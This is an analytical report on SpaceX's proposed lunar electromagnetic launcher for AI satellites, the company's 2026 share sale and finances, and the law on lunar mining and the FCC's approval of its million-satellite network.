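A satellite launched at escape speed would leave the moon but stay in orbit around the Earth, at about the moon's distance. To reach AI1's planned orbit at 600 kilometers, it would have to leave the moon slightly faster, at about 2.5 kilometers per second, and in the right direction. It would then fall toward Earth and arrive at 10.6 kilometers per second, but it would have to slow to 7.6 to stay in that orbit. Slowing down with a methane engine would take about 1.3 tonnes of propellant per tonne of satellite. Electric thrusters would need much less propellant but would take months.

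A launch velocity error of just 10 centimeters per second would put the satellite about 26 kilometers off course after three days, even before gravity magnifies the error. The satellite's thrusters could correct that, an advantage over launching lumps of rock.

SpaceX may not intend to bring the satellites back to low orbit. In its filing, SpaceX describes making satellites on the moon and deploying them "farther into space", which would avoid the braking problem. At the moon's distance, the signal delay of at least 2.6 seconds would be annoying in a conversation but would hardly matter for a computing job that runs for hours.

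### From Clarke to O'Neill

The idea is much older than SpaceX. In 1937 the engineer Edwin Northrup described a coil-driven launcher for trips to the moon in his book *Zero to Eighty*, according to *Infrastructure mass on the moon* by Green Launch, which is developing a competing launch method. In 1950 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published "Electromagnetic Launching as a Major Contribution to Space-Flight" in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. He wanted to launch rocket fuel from the moon so that spacecraft wouldn't have to carry all their fuel up from Earth.

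Gerard O'Neill gave the machine its modern form and its name. "The Colonization of Space", published in *Physics Today* in 1974, set out his plan for settlements in space. His launcher would throw baseball-sized pieces of lunar ore to the construction site.

O'Neill then built a prototype with Henry Kolm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a group of students, including Eric Drexler, who later became known for his ideas on nanotechnology. Smith (2026) reports in *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones* that the first model reached 33 g and the second several hundred. Smith was writing for the Space Studies Institute, which O'Neill founded. Green Launch gives a figure of 1,800 g by 1980, probably for a later model.

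According to David, the later prototypes showed that a mass driver only 160 meters long could launch material off the moon. That is the length the formula gives for 1,800 g, so the claim depends on a full-length track keeping up the acceleration of a short laboratory machine. At 1,800 g, a load reaches only about 190 meters per second in the first meter. The rest of the track is harder, because the coils have to switch faster and deliver more power as the load speeds up. The prototypes demonstrated the acceleration but not that a full-length track could sustain it, although Smith thinks they proved conclusively that the necessary speeds are feasible.

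Smith also objects to SpaceX's use of the name "mass driver", arguing that a catapult for large satellites isn't one. O'Neill's mass driver was a loop in which many small buckets picked up material, released it and came round again.

Small loads put much less strain on the power supply. O'Neill's team envisioned a launcher several kilometers long that would send 600,000 tons of rock a year to a Lagrange point, where an object can keep its position relative to the Earth and the moon. That works out to about 19 kilograms per second and would require a fairly steady 54 megawatts rather than multi-gigawatt bursts. Any damage to the rock during launch wouldn't matter.

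SpaceX could copy this approach by launching parts and putting the satellites together in space. But it would then need a way to catch the parts, as well as robots to assemble them. SpaceX told investors that it doesn't currently expect significant assembly in orbit for its AI satellites, though it was describing the ones it plans to launch from Earth.

### The nearest working machines

The aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford* has electromagnetic catapults, made by General Atomics, that can launch a 45-tonne aircraft at about 240 kilometers per hour from a track roughly 90 meters long. Spinning rotors store the energy between launches. Each launch uses up to about 120 megajoules, while an AI1 leaving the moon would need nearly 50 times as much.

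In 2008 a US Navy railgun fired a projectile of about 3 kilograms at 2.5 kilometers per second, slightly above lunar escape speed. The acceleration was tens of thousands of g, far too much for a satellite, and the Navy stopped work on the gun in 2021. SpaceX needs to launch a much heavier load at that speed. Another machine has moved more than enough weight, but at only about 3% of the necessary speed.

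Robert Peterkin of General Atomics wants to base the launcher on the carrier catapult. In a 2023 report for the US Air Force's research office, he argued for a solar-powered launcher on the moon that needs no fuel from Earth. He told David that the government should pay to develop the catapult into a faster, lighter machine. General Atomics would be an obvious candidate for that money, but the catapult is a sensible place to start because the Navy already uses it under demanding conditions.

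Cislunar Space's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026) names Helios, Auriga Space and Electromagnetic Launch Inc. as other companies developing the technology, and notes that current machines can launch only small loads. It also reports warnings that a launcher on the moon could become a weapon. A tonne of material from the moon would hit the atmosphere with about as much energy as 14 tonnes of TNT. It would take days to arrive and would lose much of that energy in the air, so a missile would be a more practical weapon against targets on the ground. Satellites are more fragile, so the launcher would be a greater threat to them.

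### How heavy would the launcher be?

*Minimal mass design of a tensegrity tower for lunar electromagnetic launching* (2021) describes a launcher light enough to bring from Earth. A tensegrity structure consists of stiff rods held in place by tight cables, which saves weight. The proposed tower is 83 meters tall and weighs 112 tonnes, slightly more than one Starship could carry. It would launch 1,500 kilograms at 2.2 kilometers per second.

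To reach that speed in 83 meters, the launcher would have to accelerate its load at about 3,000 g. AI1 would press on its supports with the force that 6,000 tonnes exerts on Earth, which would almost certainly crush it. The launch would last less than a tenth of a second and require about 50 gigawatts of power. The speed is also below the moon's escape speed, so the load would fall back unless it had an engine or another spacecraft caught it.

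Each shot would use 2,860 kilowatt-hours, nearly three times the energy that ends up in the load. The study estimates that 250 square meters of solar panels would take about 170 hours to supply that much. At that rate, or about one shot a week, the launcher would send up less than 80 tonnes a year. Adding panels would raise that total fairly easily, since AI1's 600 square meters of panels could supply the energy for a shot in about 19 hours.

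The design is useful for launching metal, oxygen or water, but satellites need a much longer track. If a 2.9-kilometer track weighed 100 kilograms per meter, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would weigh 290 tonnes without power storage and take three Starships to deliver. If each landing needed ten tankers and 95% of each satellite were made on the moon, SpaceX would have to launch about 3,500 AI1s before the track saved as much weight in launches from Earth as its delivery required. At a tonne per meter, SpaceX would have to launch about 35,000. It could reduce those numbers by making the coils from lunar aluminum, which conducts electricity well.

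Gerut reports that SpaceX would ship the launcher's components on Starships, while Musk expects manufacturing on the moon to make the launcher possible. Both could be true if the switches and control systems came from Earth and the heavy coils and supports came from the lunar factory. The factory would then have to be running well before SpaceX could use the launcher.

### What SpaceX has published

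SpaceX has published little about its own design. David reported that Musk showed pictures of a mass driver in a presentation on 21 March. In its filing, SpaceX expects "high-frequency, low-cost launches" but refers only to the "potential use" of the launcher. Its definition of the launcher and its plan for a lunar economy include no track length, launch speed, maximum load or completion date.

*SpaceX is bringing the Mass Driver idea back to life*, an article on a Ukrainian government space center's website, describes the launcher as Musk's public vision and not an approved program with a budget. That still seems right. Engineers can check very little from the pictures and goals, which leave out the most important choice, the satellites' acceleration.

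SpaceX's goals for the launcher also differ between documents. In its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), a collection of sales material for the share offering, SpaceX aims to increase AI computing to "terawatts annually". In his February memo, Musk gave a figure of 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year.

A single 100 g track could meet the smaller goal of launching one terawatt of satellites a year, or 10 million tonnes, if it launched a two-tonne satellite every six seconds. This would use about 0.9 gigawatts of power before losses. Even the lower figure in Musk's memo would require launching about 80 of these satellites a second. If each track handled one satellite at a time, SpaceX would need about 190 tracks running day and night.

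## How SpaceX would pay for its moon plans

SpaceX can pay for a lunar factory and its launcher from its earnings, by borrowing or by selling shares. NASA's contracts add little to those earnings. In the first nine months of 2026 SpaceX had revenue of about $27 billion and spent $48 billion on buildings, equipment and satellites. Most of that went to AI data centers on Earth.

### The share sale

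In its filing of 3 June 2026, SpaceX offered 555.6 million new shares, about 4% of the company, at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total. It expected to keep $74.4 billion after fees, or $85.7 billion if the banks used their option to buy more shares. SpaceX went public that month at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, a record according to Osmonbekov. That valuation matches the total number of shares in the filing multiplied by $135, so SpaceX presumably got the price it expected.

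The valuation includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, worth about $176 billion at the offer price, which Musk keeps only if SpaceX meets certain targets. The block of shares that depends partly on huge data centers beyond Earth was worth about $41 billion.

SpaceX said it would spend the money on AI computing, rockets and launch sites, and satellites, and use anything left over for general corporate purposes. The moon isn't on the list. But SpaceX told investors that its managers would have "significant flexibility" in spending the money, and Musk was to hold about 82% of the votes after the sale, so other shareholders couldn't outvote him if he decided to spend it on a lunar factory.

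### Where the money comes from

SpaceX reports its results in three segments. The table gives the figures for 2025, recalculated to include xAI and X.

| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
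| AI (Grok, X and data centers) | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | −$2.6 billion | $20.7 billion |

Starlink was the only part of SpaceX that made an operating profit. It had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. But average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $66 in early 2026, as SpaceX expanded abroad and added cheaper plans.

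SpaceX's launch segment lost money in 2025 because the company spent $3 billion on Starship research and development. Without that spending, the segment would have earned about $2.3 billion. It also gets no revenue for launching SpaceX's own satellites, which accounted for 122 of the 165 Falcon launches that year. The segment's loss is therefore a poor measure of whether rockets are a good business for SpaceX.

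The US government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, down from 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The 2025 share was about $3.9 billion. Phillips (2026), in *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam*, names NASA, the military and the intelligence agencies among the main customers. NASA alone paid roughly $2 billion in fiscal 2025. Government revenue has risen in dollars, but its share has fallen because Starlink grew faster.

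### Two quarters as a public company

SpaceX's results changed quickly in 2026.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $7.8 billion | $14.6 billion |
| of which AI | $0.8 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.9 billion | −$0.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Net profit or loss | −$4.3 billion | −$0.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
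| Capital spending | $10.1 billion | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |

SpaceX's launch business had an operating loss of $542 million in the second quarter, Kovac reported. AI lost another $1.26 billion, and Starlink's profit covered most of both segments' losses. The whole company's net loss was almost the same as the launch business's operating loss, at $541 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

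By the third quarter, SpaceX was making an operating profit. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue had nearly tripled in three months and passed the Starlink segment's $5.25 billion. Launch revenue was $1.77 billion. Net profit was $1.6 billion higher than operating profit, so more than a third of net profit came from outside the company's operations, perhaps from investment gains or a tax benefit.

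Much of the new AI revenue comes from leasing out chips. In May, SpaceX agreed to lease about 325,000 AI chips to Anthropic, whose model Claude competes with SpaceX's Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue and a quarter of its total revenue. Anthropic may therefore account for a larger share of SpaceX's revenue than the US government did in 2025.

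Either side can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the payments could stop before the end date. SpaceX has other customers, though. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales from new cloud agreements.

### What SpaceX has budgeted for the moon

SpaceX's filing gives no budget for lunar factories and doesn't mention them in the uses of the share-sale money or the breakdown of capital spending. SpaceX lists the lunar economy as part of its growth strategy for the Space segment, but most of the increase in that segment's capital spending in 2025 went to launch sites for Starship.

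Starship is therefore the closest thing to an investment in the factory. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship so far, but it would need the rocket for AI satellites and Starlink even if it never built anything on the moon, so the spending is weak evidence that the company is serious about the factory.

The cost of delivering a factory depends mostly on the price of a launch. Suppose the factory weighs 10,000 tonnes, and SpaceX needs 12 Starship launches to land each 100 tonnes:

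delivery cost = (10,000 ÷ 100) × 12 × cost per launch

At $100 million per launch, delivery would cost $120 billion, more than one and a half times what SpaceX expected to raise from the share sale. At $20 million, the price SpaceX needs for cheap orbital data centers, it would cost $24 billion, less than four months of capital spending at the third-quarter rate. Neither figure includes the factory's equipment or the 100 landers that would stay on the moon. SpaceX could afford to deliver a factory if Starship became very cheap, but probably not otherwise.

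A small start would be much more affordable. At the higher price, launches to land the first 100 tonnes of equipment would cost $1.2 billion, about six days of capital spending. SpaceX might then pay for the factory gradually if robots could build most of it from lunar material, but nobody has shown that they can.

SpaceX will have to make other large payments first. It took out a $20 billion loan, mainly to repay the debts of X and xAI. The loan comes due in September 2027, though SpaceX can extend it by six months. SpaceX has also agreed to pay $19.6 billion in cash and shares for radio frequencies and expects to complete the deal in November 2027. Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028 and its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. If these forecasts are right, SpaceX will be borrowing heavily for data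 centers and satellites when it would have to start paying for a factory.

SpaceX told investors that it could move money between segments if it needed fewer data centers than planned. At its current rate of spending, a 5% cut would free up about $4 billion a year, more than it spent on Starship research in 2025. But falling demand for data centers would weaken the case for making AI satellites on the moon.

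### How NASA's contract compares

An equal eighth of the CLPS 2 ceiling, about $125 million a year, isn't a promise from NASA, but it is useful for scale.

| Yearly amount | Size | $125 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's revenue, 2025 | $18.7 billion | 0.7% |
| SpaceX's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate | $58 billion | 0.2% |
| Capital spending on AI, 2025 | $12.7 billion | 1% |
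| Capital spending on AI at the second-quarter 2026 rate | $63 billion | 0.2% |
| Starship research and development, 2025 | $3 billion | 4% |
| NASA's payments to SpaceX, fiscal 2025 | About $2 billion | 6% |

In the second quarter, SpaceX spent $125 million on AI equipment and buildings about every 17 hours. Anthropic's monthly payment is ten times that amount. If SpaceX won every order up to the ceiling, the $1 billion a year would increase its income from NASA by half but add less than 2% to its total revenue at the third-quarter rate.

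The contract would also contribute little towards the cost of a factory. An equal share over the full ten years would be $1.25 billion, enough to pay for the launches needed for about one full Starship delivery at $100 million per launch.

### Why SpaceX might still want the orders

A NASA order would pay SpaceX for landings that it has to practice anyway. The first few cargo landings will be the riskiest, and NASA's payments would reduce SpaceX's losses if one failed. Phillips notes that SpaceX's government launch contracts usually pay at milestones. If CLPS 2 orders work the same way, SpaceX would receive some of the money before it lands.

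Successful landings would also help SpaceX raise money. Banks and investors have no good way to judge the risk of delivering a factory to the moon on Starship, which has never landed there. After several deliveries for NASA, they could judge it by how often the ship arrived safely, how many tankers it needed and what that cost.

SpaceX could also save money by sharing what NASA builds. If both worked near the same site, NASA's power stations, communications links and ground surveys could support SpaceX's first experiments. Even NASA's small early power system could run a test of a digger or a small melting cell. SpaceX would need NASA's permission to use any of it, and a cargo delivery contract doesn't include that permission.

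But every moon landing would use rockets that SpaceX could fill with its own satellites. Semafor reported that SpaceX warned investors it might put its orbital computing goals ahead of new government work, and a rough calculation shows why. Anthropic's rent works out at about $46,000 a year per chip, or $3.3 million for the 72 chips that each AI1 satellite would carry. At 30 to 50 satellites per launch, the 12 launches for one moon landing could instead put 360 to 600 AI1s into orbit. If customers paid the same rent for chips in orbit, these satellites would bring in $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year.

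SpaceX would have to spend much of that revenue on the satellites and their chips. Customers may also pay less for chips in orbit because those chips are harder to use for training. Still, NASA is paying Blue Origin at most $234 million for a landing. While Starships are scarce, SpaceX will probably find NASA's small deliveries unattractive unless it can combine several on one ship or charge much more.

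### Is the factory there to support the share price?

Critics of the share sale argued that its price depended more on faith in Musk than on SpaceX's business. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that 200 companies in the S&P 500 had higher revenue than SpaceX in 2025, and argued that the price depended on expected growth and "investor servility to Musk". By August, investors worried that Musk had oversold the company's prospects in space travel and AI, according to Fortune (2026).

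A reader might suspect that the lunar factory exists mainly to support the share price. The plan has no published budget or completion date, and nobody can check the enormous figures Musk has given for its potential. SpaceX also used the plan to sell the shares, listing "lunar manufacturing & transport" among its future markets, along with asteroid mining, in a factsheet for investors.

A high share price matters a great deal to SpaceX because it often buys companies with its own shares. It bought xAI that way and has agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor. That purchase takes 444 million new shares at $135 each, but would take twice as many at half the price, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of SpaceX.

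SpaceX put no value on the lunar market in its filing and warned that the business might never be viable, which is some evidence that it isn't using the moon to support its share price. Gerut reports that Musk can't sell any of his shares until 2027, so he can't profit quickly from talking up the price.

SpaceX's shares fell despite Musk's talk of moon factories on the August earnings call. SiliconANGLE attributed the drop to capital spending, which was $18.4 billion in the quarter, when analysts had expected about $13 billion. Shareholders seem to care much more about SpaceX's spending on data centers than about what it might build on the moon.

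SpaceX defends its plans mainly by pointing to its record. It says in its filing that it raised just over $9 billion from shareholders to build its rocket and Starlink businesses. It used cheap launches to create Starlink, which started service in 2020 and now earns most of the profit, and it wants to repeat this with AI satellites and then the moon. Starlink is a good reason to take SpaceX's plans for large satellite networks seriously. It is less useful for judging the factory, because people were already paying for internet service when SpaceX entered that market, and no one buys goods made on the moon.

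Some figures support the AI spending. *PitchBook* reviewed an earlier draft of the filing in which SpaceX put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* combines this figure with the Anthropic contract and concludes that SpaceX could earn back its investment in under a month. The two clusters use 430 megawatts, so they would cost about $1.16 billion, slightly less than one monthly payment under the contract.

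That calculation almost certainly leaves out the chips, which are the most expensive part of a data center. SpaceX's capital spending on AI from 2023 to March 2026 was $26.5 billion. Anthropic's payments would take about 21 months to cover that, not counting electricity and other running costs. This is still a quick return, especially since SpaceX keeps some of the computers for itself, but it depends on Anthropic remaining a customer.

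The share-price theory doesn't fully explain the plan. Musk probably means to build the factory, since he has talked about settling other worlds for most of SpaceX's history. Even so, SpaceX has not yet given investors a cost estimate or a date by which it expects the factory to earn money.

### What investors are paying for

The shares rose soon after the June sale, then lost about half their value from the peak by early August, according to Fortune. They fell another 11% after the first results, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, though other reports gave smaller drops. XTB (2026), a broker, then valued the company at $1.6 trillion, about a tenth less than at the sale, and still called the valuation "extremely demanding".

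*SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that analysts raised their forecasts of both profit and capital spending after those results. By mid-October the shares had recovered to $156.76, according to Google, which also showed ratings from 35 analysts. Of these, 28 recommended buying and two recommended selling. Their 12-month price targets averaged $216 but ranged from $75 to $450, probably because the analysts were making very different assumptions about AI.

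At the offer price, investors paid about 95 times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. At the October price and the share count in the June filing, the company was worth about $2 trillion, or 35 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The share price had risen, but revenue had grown faster, so the shares were cheaper relative to revenue.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm, forecast that SpaceX's rocket and Starlink business, excluding xAI, would have revenue of $150 billion in 2040 and earnings of $95 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation. If investors then paid 20 times those earnings, a generous multiple chosen for illustration, the business would be worth $1.9 trillion.

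That is only slightly more than the whole company was worth in June 2026. Someone who bought shares then and wants a return of 10% a year would need SpaceX to be worth:

$1.77 trillion × 1.1¹⁴ = $6.7 trillion in 2040

AI and any newer businesses would therefore have to supply nearly $5 trillion of the value. Some of it could come from AI data centers on the ground, which already earn SpaceX money. The rest would have to come from satellites the company hasn't launched or markets that don't exist yet, possibly including some on the moon.

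Musk expects much faster growth, with revenue of $1 trillion by 2030. Revenue would have to roughly double every year until then from the third-quarter rate of $58 billion a year. A lunar factory could hardly contribute by then, since SpaceX has yet to land anything on the moon. If SpaceX came close to the target, it could easily afford to try building one. If AI revenue stopped growing while the data center bills continued, the factory would be one of the easiest plans to postpone, because SpaceX has no customers waiting for it and has promised no opening date.

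## The law on lunar mining and satellite licenses

International law requires the US government to authorize and continually supervise what American companies do in space, so SpaceX would need more than money to start mining the moon. Congress has never told an agency to authorize or supervise a mine or a factory in space. The AI satellites are further along because a federal agency already licenses the radio links they need.

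| Activity | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launches from Earth and returns | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Licenses Starship flights |
| Radio links to satellites | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Approved part of the plan for up to a million satellites |
| Mining and manufacturing on the moon | No agency clearly responsible | Commerce Department told to propose a process |
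| Launches from the moon | No agency clearly responsible | The FAA's launch law covers only launches from Earth |

### Owning the ore but not the ground

Most of the relevant law comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, including the US, Russia and China. Four of its articles matter most for a lunar mine:

- **Article I** lets every country explore and use the moon and gives all of them free access to all areas.
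- **Article II** bars countries from claiming territory there, whether by declaring sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
- **Article VI** makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space.
- **Article IX** requires countries to show "due regard" for each other's activities and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention mining. In 2015 Congress passed a law that lets US citizens and companies own, use and sell any material they extract in space. They don't own the material until they extract it, and the law states that the US isn't claiming sovereignty over any part of space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

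Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though no country owns the ocean. They also point out that the US and the Soviet Union treated the moon rocks they brought home as their own property. In 1993 Sotheby's sold a few grains of Soviet lunar soil for $442,500.

Critics answer that mining differs from fishing because fish reproduce, while a mine uses up its deposit and occupies the same ground for years, which looks a lot like the "use or occupation" in Article II. They can also cite the law of the sea, since most countries accept that an international authority should control mining on the deep seabed. They further object that Congress can't grant property rights where the US has no sovereignty.

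The 1979 Moon Agreement would have settled the question of who owns lunar resources by making them the "common heritage of mankind", under international management. Fewer than 20 countries are members, and the US, Russia and China aren't among them. Supporters of mining can reasonably argue that the agreement would have been unnecessary if the 1967 treaty had already banned private ownership of lunar material.

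The case for ownership is strongest for ordinary soil. Suppose SpaceX made 100,000 two-tonne satellites a year entirely out of aluminum. At seven tonnes of soil per tonne of metal, it would have to strip a little less than a meter of soil from one square kilometer each year. The moon's surface covers about 38 million square kilometers, so nobody else would run short. Ice and sunlit ground near the poles are much scarcer, and a company that took the best of either would leave little for anyone else.

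### The Artemis Accords

The US has tried to build support for its reading of the treaty through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that it and seven other countries signed in October 2020. Signatories agree that extracting resources isn't in itself a claim to territory. More than 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but the accords are political commitments and aren't legally binding.

They also agree to use "safety zones". An operator announces where it is working and what could go wrong there, such as a landing that throws dust at nearby equipment. Other signatories then coordinate with it before they enter the area. The zone should be no bigger than the work requires and end when the work does. It doesn't give the operator a right to keep others out, and signatories promise to respect free access to the whole moon.

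China and Russia haven't signed the Artemis Accords. They are planning a base near the moon's south pole, the International Lunar Research Station, and have recruited partners for it. In 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, compared the American approach to an invasion. Thailand has joined both the accords and the Chinese-Russian project. A US law in force since 2011 largely prevents NASA from working directly with China, which makes it harder for the US and China to coordinate, though they are the two countries most likely to meet at the south pole.

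### Two operators on one ridge

Suppose SpaceX builds a solar power station on a ridge near Shackleton Crater, and a Chinese mission later wants to land on the same ridge. SpaceX would own its panels but not the ground under them. China would have the right to land nearby if it showed due regard for SpaceX's work. If China expected the landing to cause harmful interference, it would have to consult the US government first.

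Nobody has settled what counts as harmful. Shade is an obvious problem. The sun never rises more than about 1.5 degrees above the horizon at the pole itself, where on level ground:

shadow length = height ÷ tan(1.5°)

A 20-meter solar tower would cast a shadow about 760 meters long, and a parked 52-meter Starship would cast one about two kilometers long. Each shadow would swing around the site once a month. China and SpaceX could therefore cut each other's solar power without touching anything.

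If the second operator came from a country that had signed the accords, SpaceX could announce a safety zone and the two companies could agree on where to put their towers. SpaceX could cite shade and dust to justify a zone of a kilometer or more, which might cover all the good sites on a small ridge. The zones are meant to be temporary under the accords, but a factory might run for decades. By then a safety zone would be hard to tell from a claim to the land, which is the most serious objection to the system.

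China wouldn't have to recognize the zone. Neither the treaty nor the accords provide a court that both sides must accept, so the two governments would have to negotiate. The operator already on the ridge would have the advantage in those talks. US officials worry about arriving second. When Duffy ordered work on a lunar reactor in 2025, he warned that the first country to install one might declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper NASA's base.

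Operators also need to know about each other's plans early enough to change them. At a UN space meeting in 2026, a group called the Lunar Policy Platform proposed ways of sharing data about lunar missions, activities and infrastructure. It singled out the Lunar Ledger as promising, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *2026, LSC, CRP, Lunar Policy Platform UNCOPUOS* (2026). The foundation itself developed the ledger. Shared data would help two operators avoid an accident, but they would still need another way to settle which of them gets the ridge.

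### Talks at the United Nations

A working group of the UN's space committee is trying to write principles for space mining that all sides can accept. By 2025 members broadly agreed that they should protect the lunar environment and consider future generations, but not on how. According to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025), they also disagreed about sharing the benefits with countries that can't mine, about the role of companies, and about licensing and oversight.

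The group's chair and vice-chair, from Australia and Egypt, then split their draft in two. The first part of the *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*, published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), contains the ideas with general support and members' proposals that the group hadn't yet discussed in detail. The second part contains further possible additions.

In 2026 the group asked for a consolidated draft by early September and planned up to six extra meetings, starting on 24 September. It hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

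That leaves little time to settle the remaining disputes. The committee works by consensus, so the US, China or Russia can each block a text it dislikes. The committee will most likely agree on general principles and leave the hard questions to national governments. The principles would only be recommendations, so SpaceX doesn't have to wait for them.

### The request for a million satellites

SpaceX applied to the FCC for its AI satellites on 30 January 2026, and the agency opened the application for comment five days later. The FCC (2026) noted that SpaceX planned several versions of the hardware for different orbits, so the agency was reviewing satellites that SpaceX hadn't finished designing.

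Astronomers, environmental groups and competitors objected, and NASA asked for more information. SpaceX replied in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The company was polite to NASA and the astronomers but scathing about Viasat, a satellite operator, and Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink.

Amazon argued both that SpaceX was unlikely to build the network and that approving it would harm competition. SpaceX called this a contradiction, but both claims can be true if a license for satellites that don't exist yet discourages others from using the same orbits. SpaceX's better answer was that it hadn't asked for exclusive rights to any orbit.

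#### Collisions

Amazon warned that a "wall of satellites" would get in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that its network would take up only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It got that figure by drawing a tube one kilometer wide around each orbital path. Its sample layout has 1,544 paths, each about 45,000 kilometers long:

1,544 × 45,000 km × 0.79 km² = about 55 million cubic kilometers

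The total volume is 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers, so SpaceX's arithmetic is correct. But some of the tubes would be very crowded. In one part of the layout, 11,131 satellites share a single path, about four kilometers apart. Anything crossing that path would have about half a second to pass between satellites. Rockets can avoid a narrow ring if they know exactly where it is, so SpaceX is probably right that others could still launch.

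Satellites that fail are a bigger danger, because they drift out of their paths and can't dodge other objects. In March SpaceX had more than 10,000 satellites in orbit and said that only one was inactive. It plans to release the new ones at low altitude, where faulty ones fall back to Earth fairly soon, and raise the working ones after checks. But if even 1% of a million satellites failed in their final orbits, there would be 10,000 dead ones, about as many as SpaceX now operates. Near 1,000 kilometers there is so little air to slow dead satellites that they typically stay up for centuries.

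NASA raised concerns about collisions, launch times and the disposal of old satellites. It also worried that the lasers linking the satellites could disturb sensitive instruments and the star trackers that spacecraft use to find their orientation. SpaceX promised to share its deployment schedules and technical details with the agency.

#### Astronomy

SpaceX aims to keep its working satellites fainter than magnitude 7, a threshold astronomers had asked for. At that brightness, they would be barely visible to the naked eye even in the darkest skies, but still extremely bright for a large telescope. SpaceX is testing ways to shade the panels and radiators or tilt them away from observers. The threshold is only a goal, and SpaceX argued that the FCC has no power to regulate brightness.

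SpaceX offered less to infrared astronomers, whose telescopes can detect the satellites' waste heat. There are no widely accepted limits on this heat, and the company said it was working with the National Science Foundation to develop some.

#### The atmosphere

SpaceX acknowledged gaps in what scientists know about satellites burning up in the atmosphere. It proposed to start with far fewer than a million satellites, measure the effects and adjust its plans before expanding. That is sensible, but SpaceX would largely decide for itself when the effects were bad enough to stop.

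Several groups wanted the FCC to conduct a formal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act. SpaceX replied that the law exempts decisions whose effects fall entirely outside US jurisdiction, and cited Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, under which no country can own space. The argument works for a satellite in orbit but less well for one that burns up, because some of the particles will drift through the air above the US. SpaceX also noted that the FAA and other agencies already review the environmental effects of its launches.

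The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) complained a week later that SpaceX had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering". But SpaceX had used those words about its competitors' collision estimates, and had called the public's questions about the atmosphere reasonable.

### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved the plan in part on 25 November 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency regarded effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

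The decision was not very surprising, because in March the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had publicly told Amazon to worry about its own late satellites instead of filing petitions against companies launching thousands.

SpaceX asked to use six altitude bands, but the FCC accepted its debris plan only for the two below 600 kilometers, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX has to submit a final plan before it can use the other four, which start at 686 kilometers. The FCC normally requires old satellites to re-enter the atmosphere within five years. SpaceX wants the option of moving some into disposal orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the sun, and the FCC has put off deciding whether to allow this.

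In March, SpaceX's sample layout put all 998,240 satellites at 686 kilometers or higher. Unless SpaceX can fit far more of them into the two lower bands, most of the network still depends on the missing debris plan.

The license also sets deadlines:

| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites working in their assigned orbits |
|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 |

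The first deadline is very easy to meet, since SpaceX has seven years to get one satellite working. It then has until year twelve to put half the network in orbit, which the FCC usually requires within six years. The final deadline is extremely hard, because SpaceX would have to add 500,000 satellites in the last two years. At 30 to 50 per Starship, that means 14 to 23 launches a day, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the license doesn't make clear whether SpaceX has to launch all the satellites. A company that misses such deadlines usually keeps the satellites it has and loses the right to add more.

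SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has launched and removed, and how often it had to act to avoid a close approach. These reports will give outsiders their first regular data on how safely the network runs. SpaceX can use its backup radio links only if they don't interfere with other authorized users.

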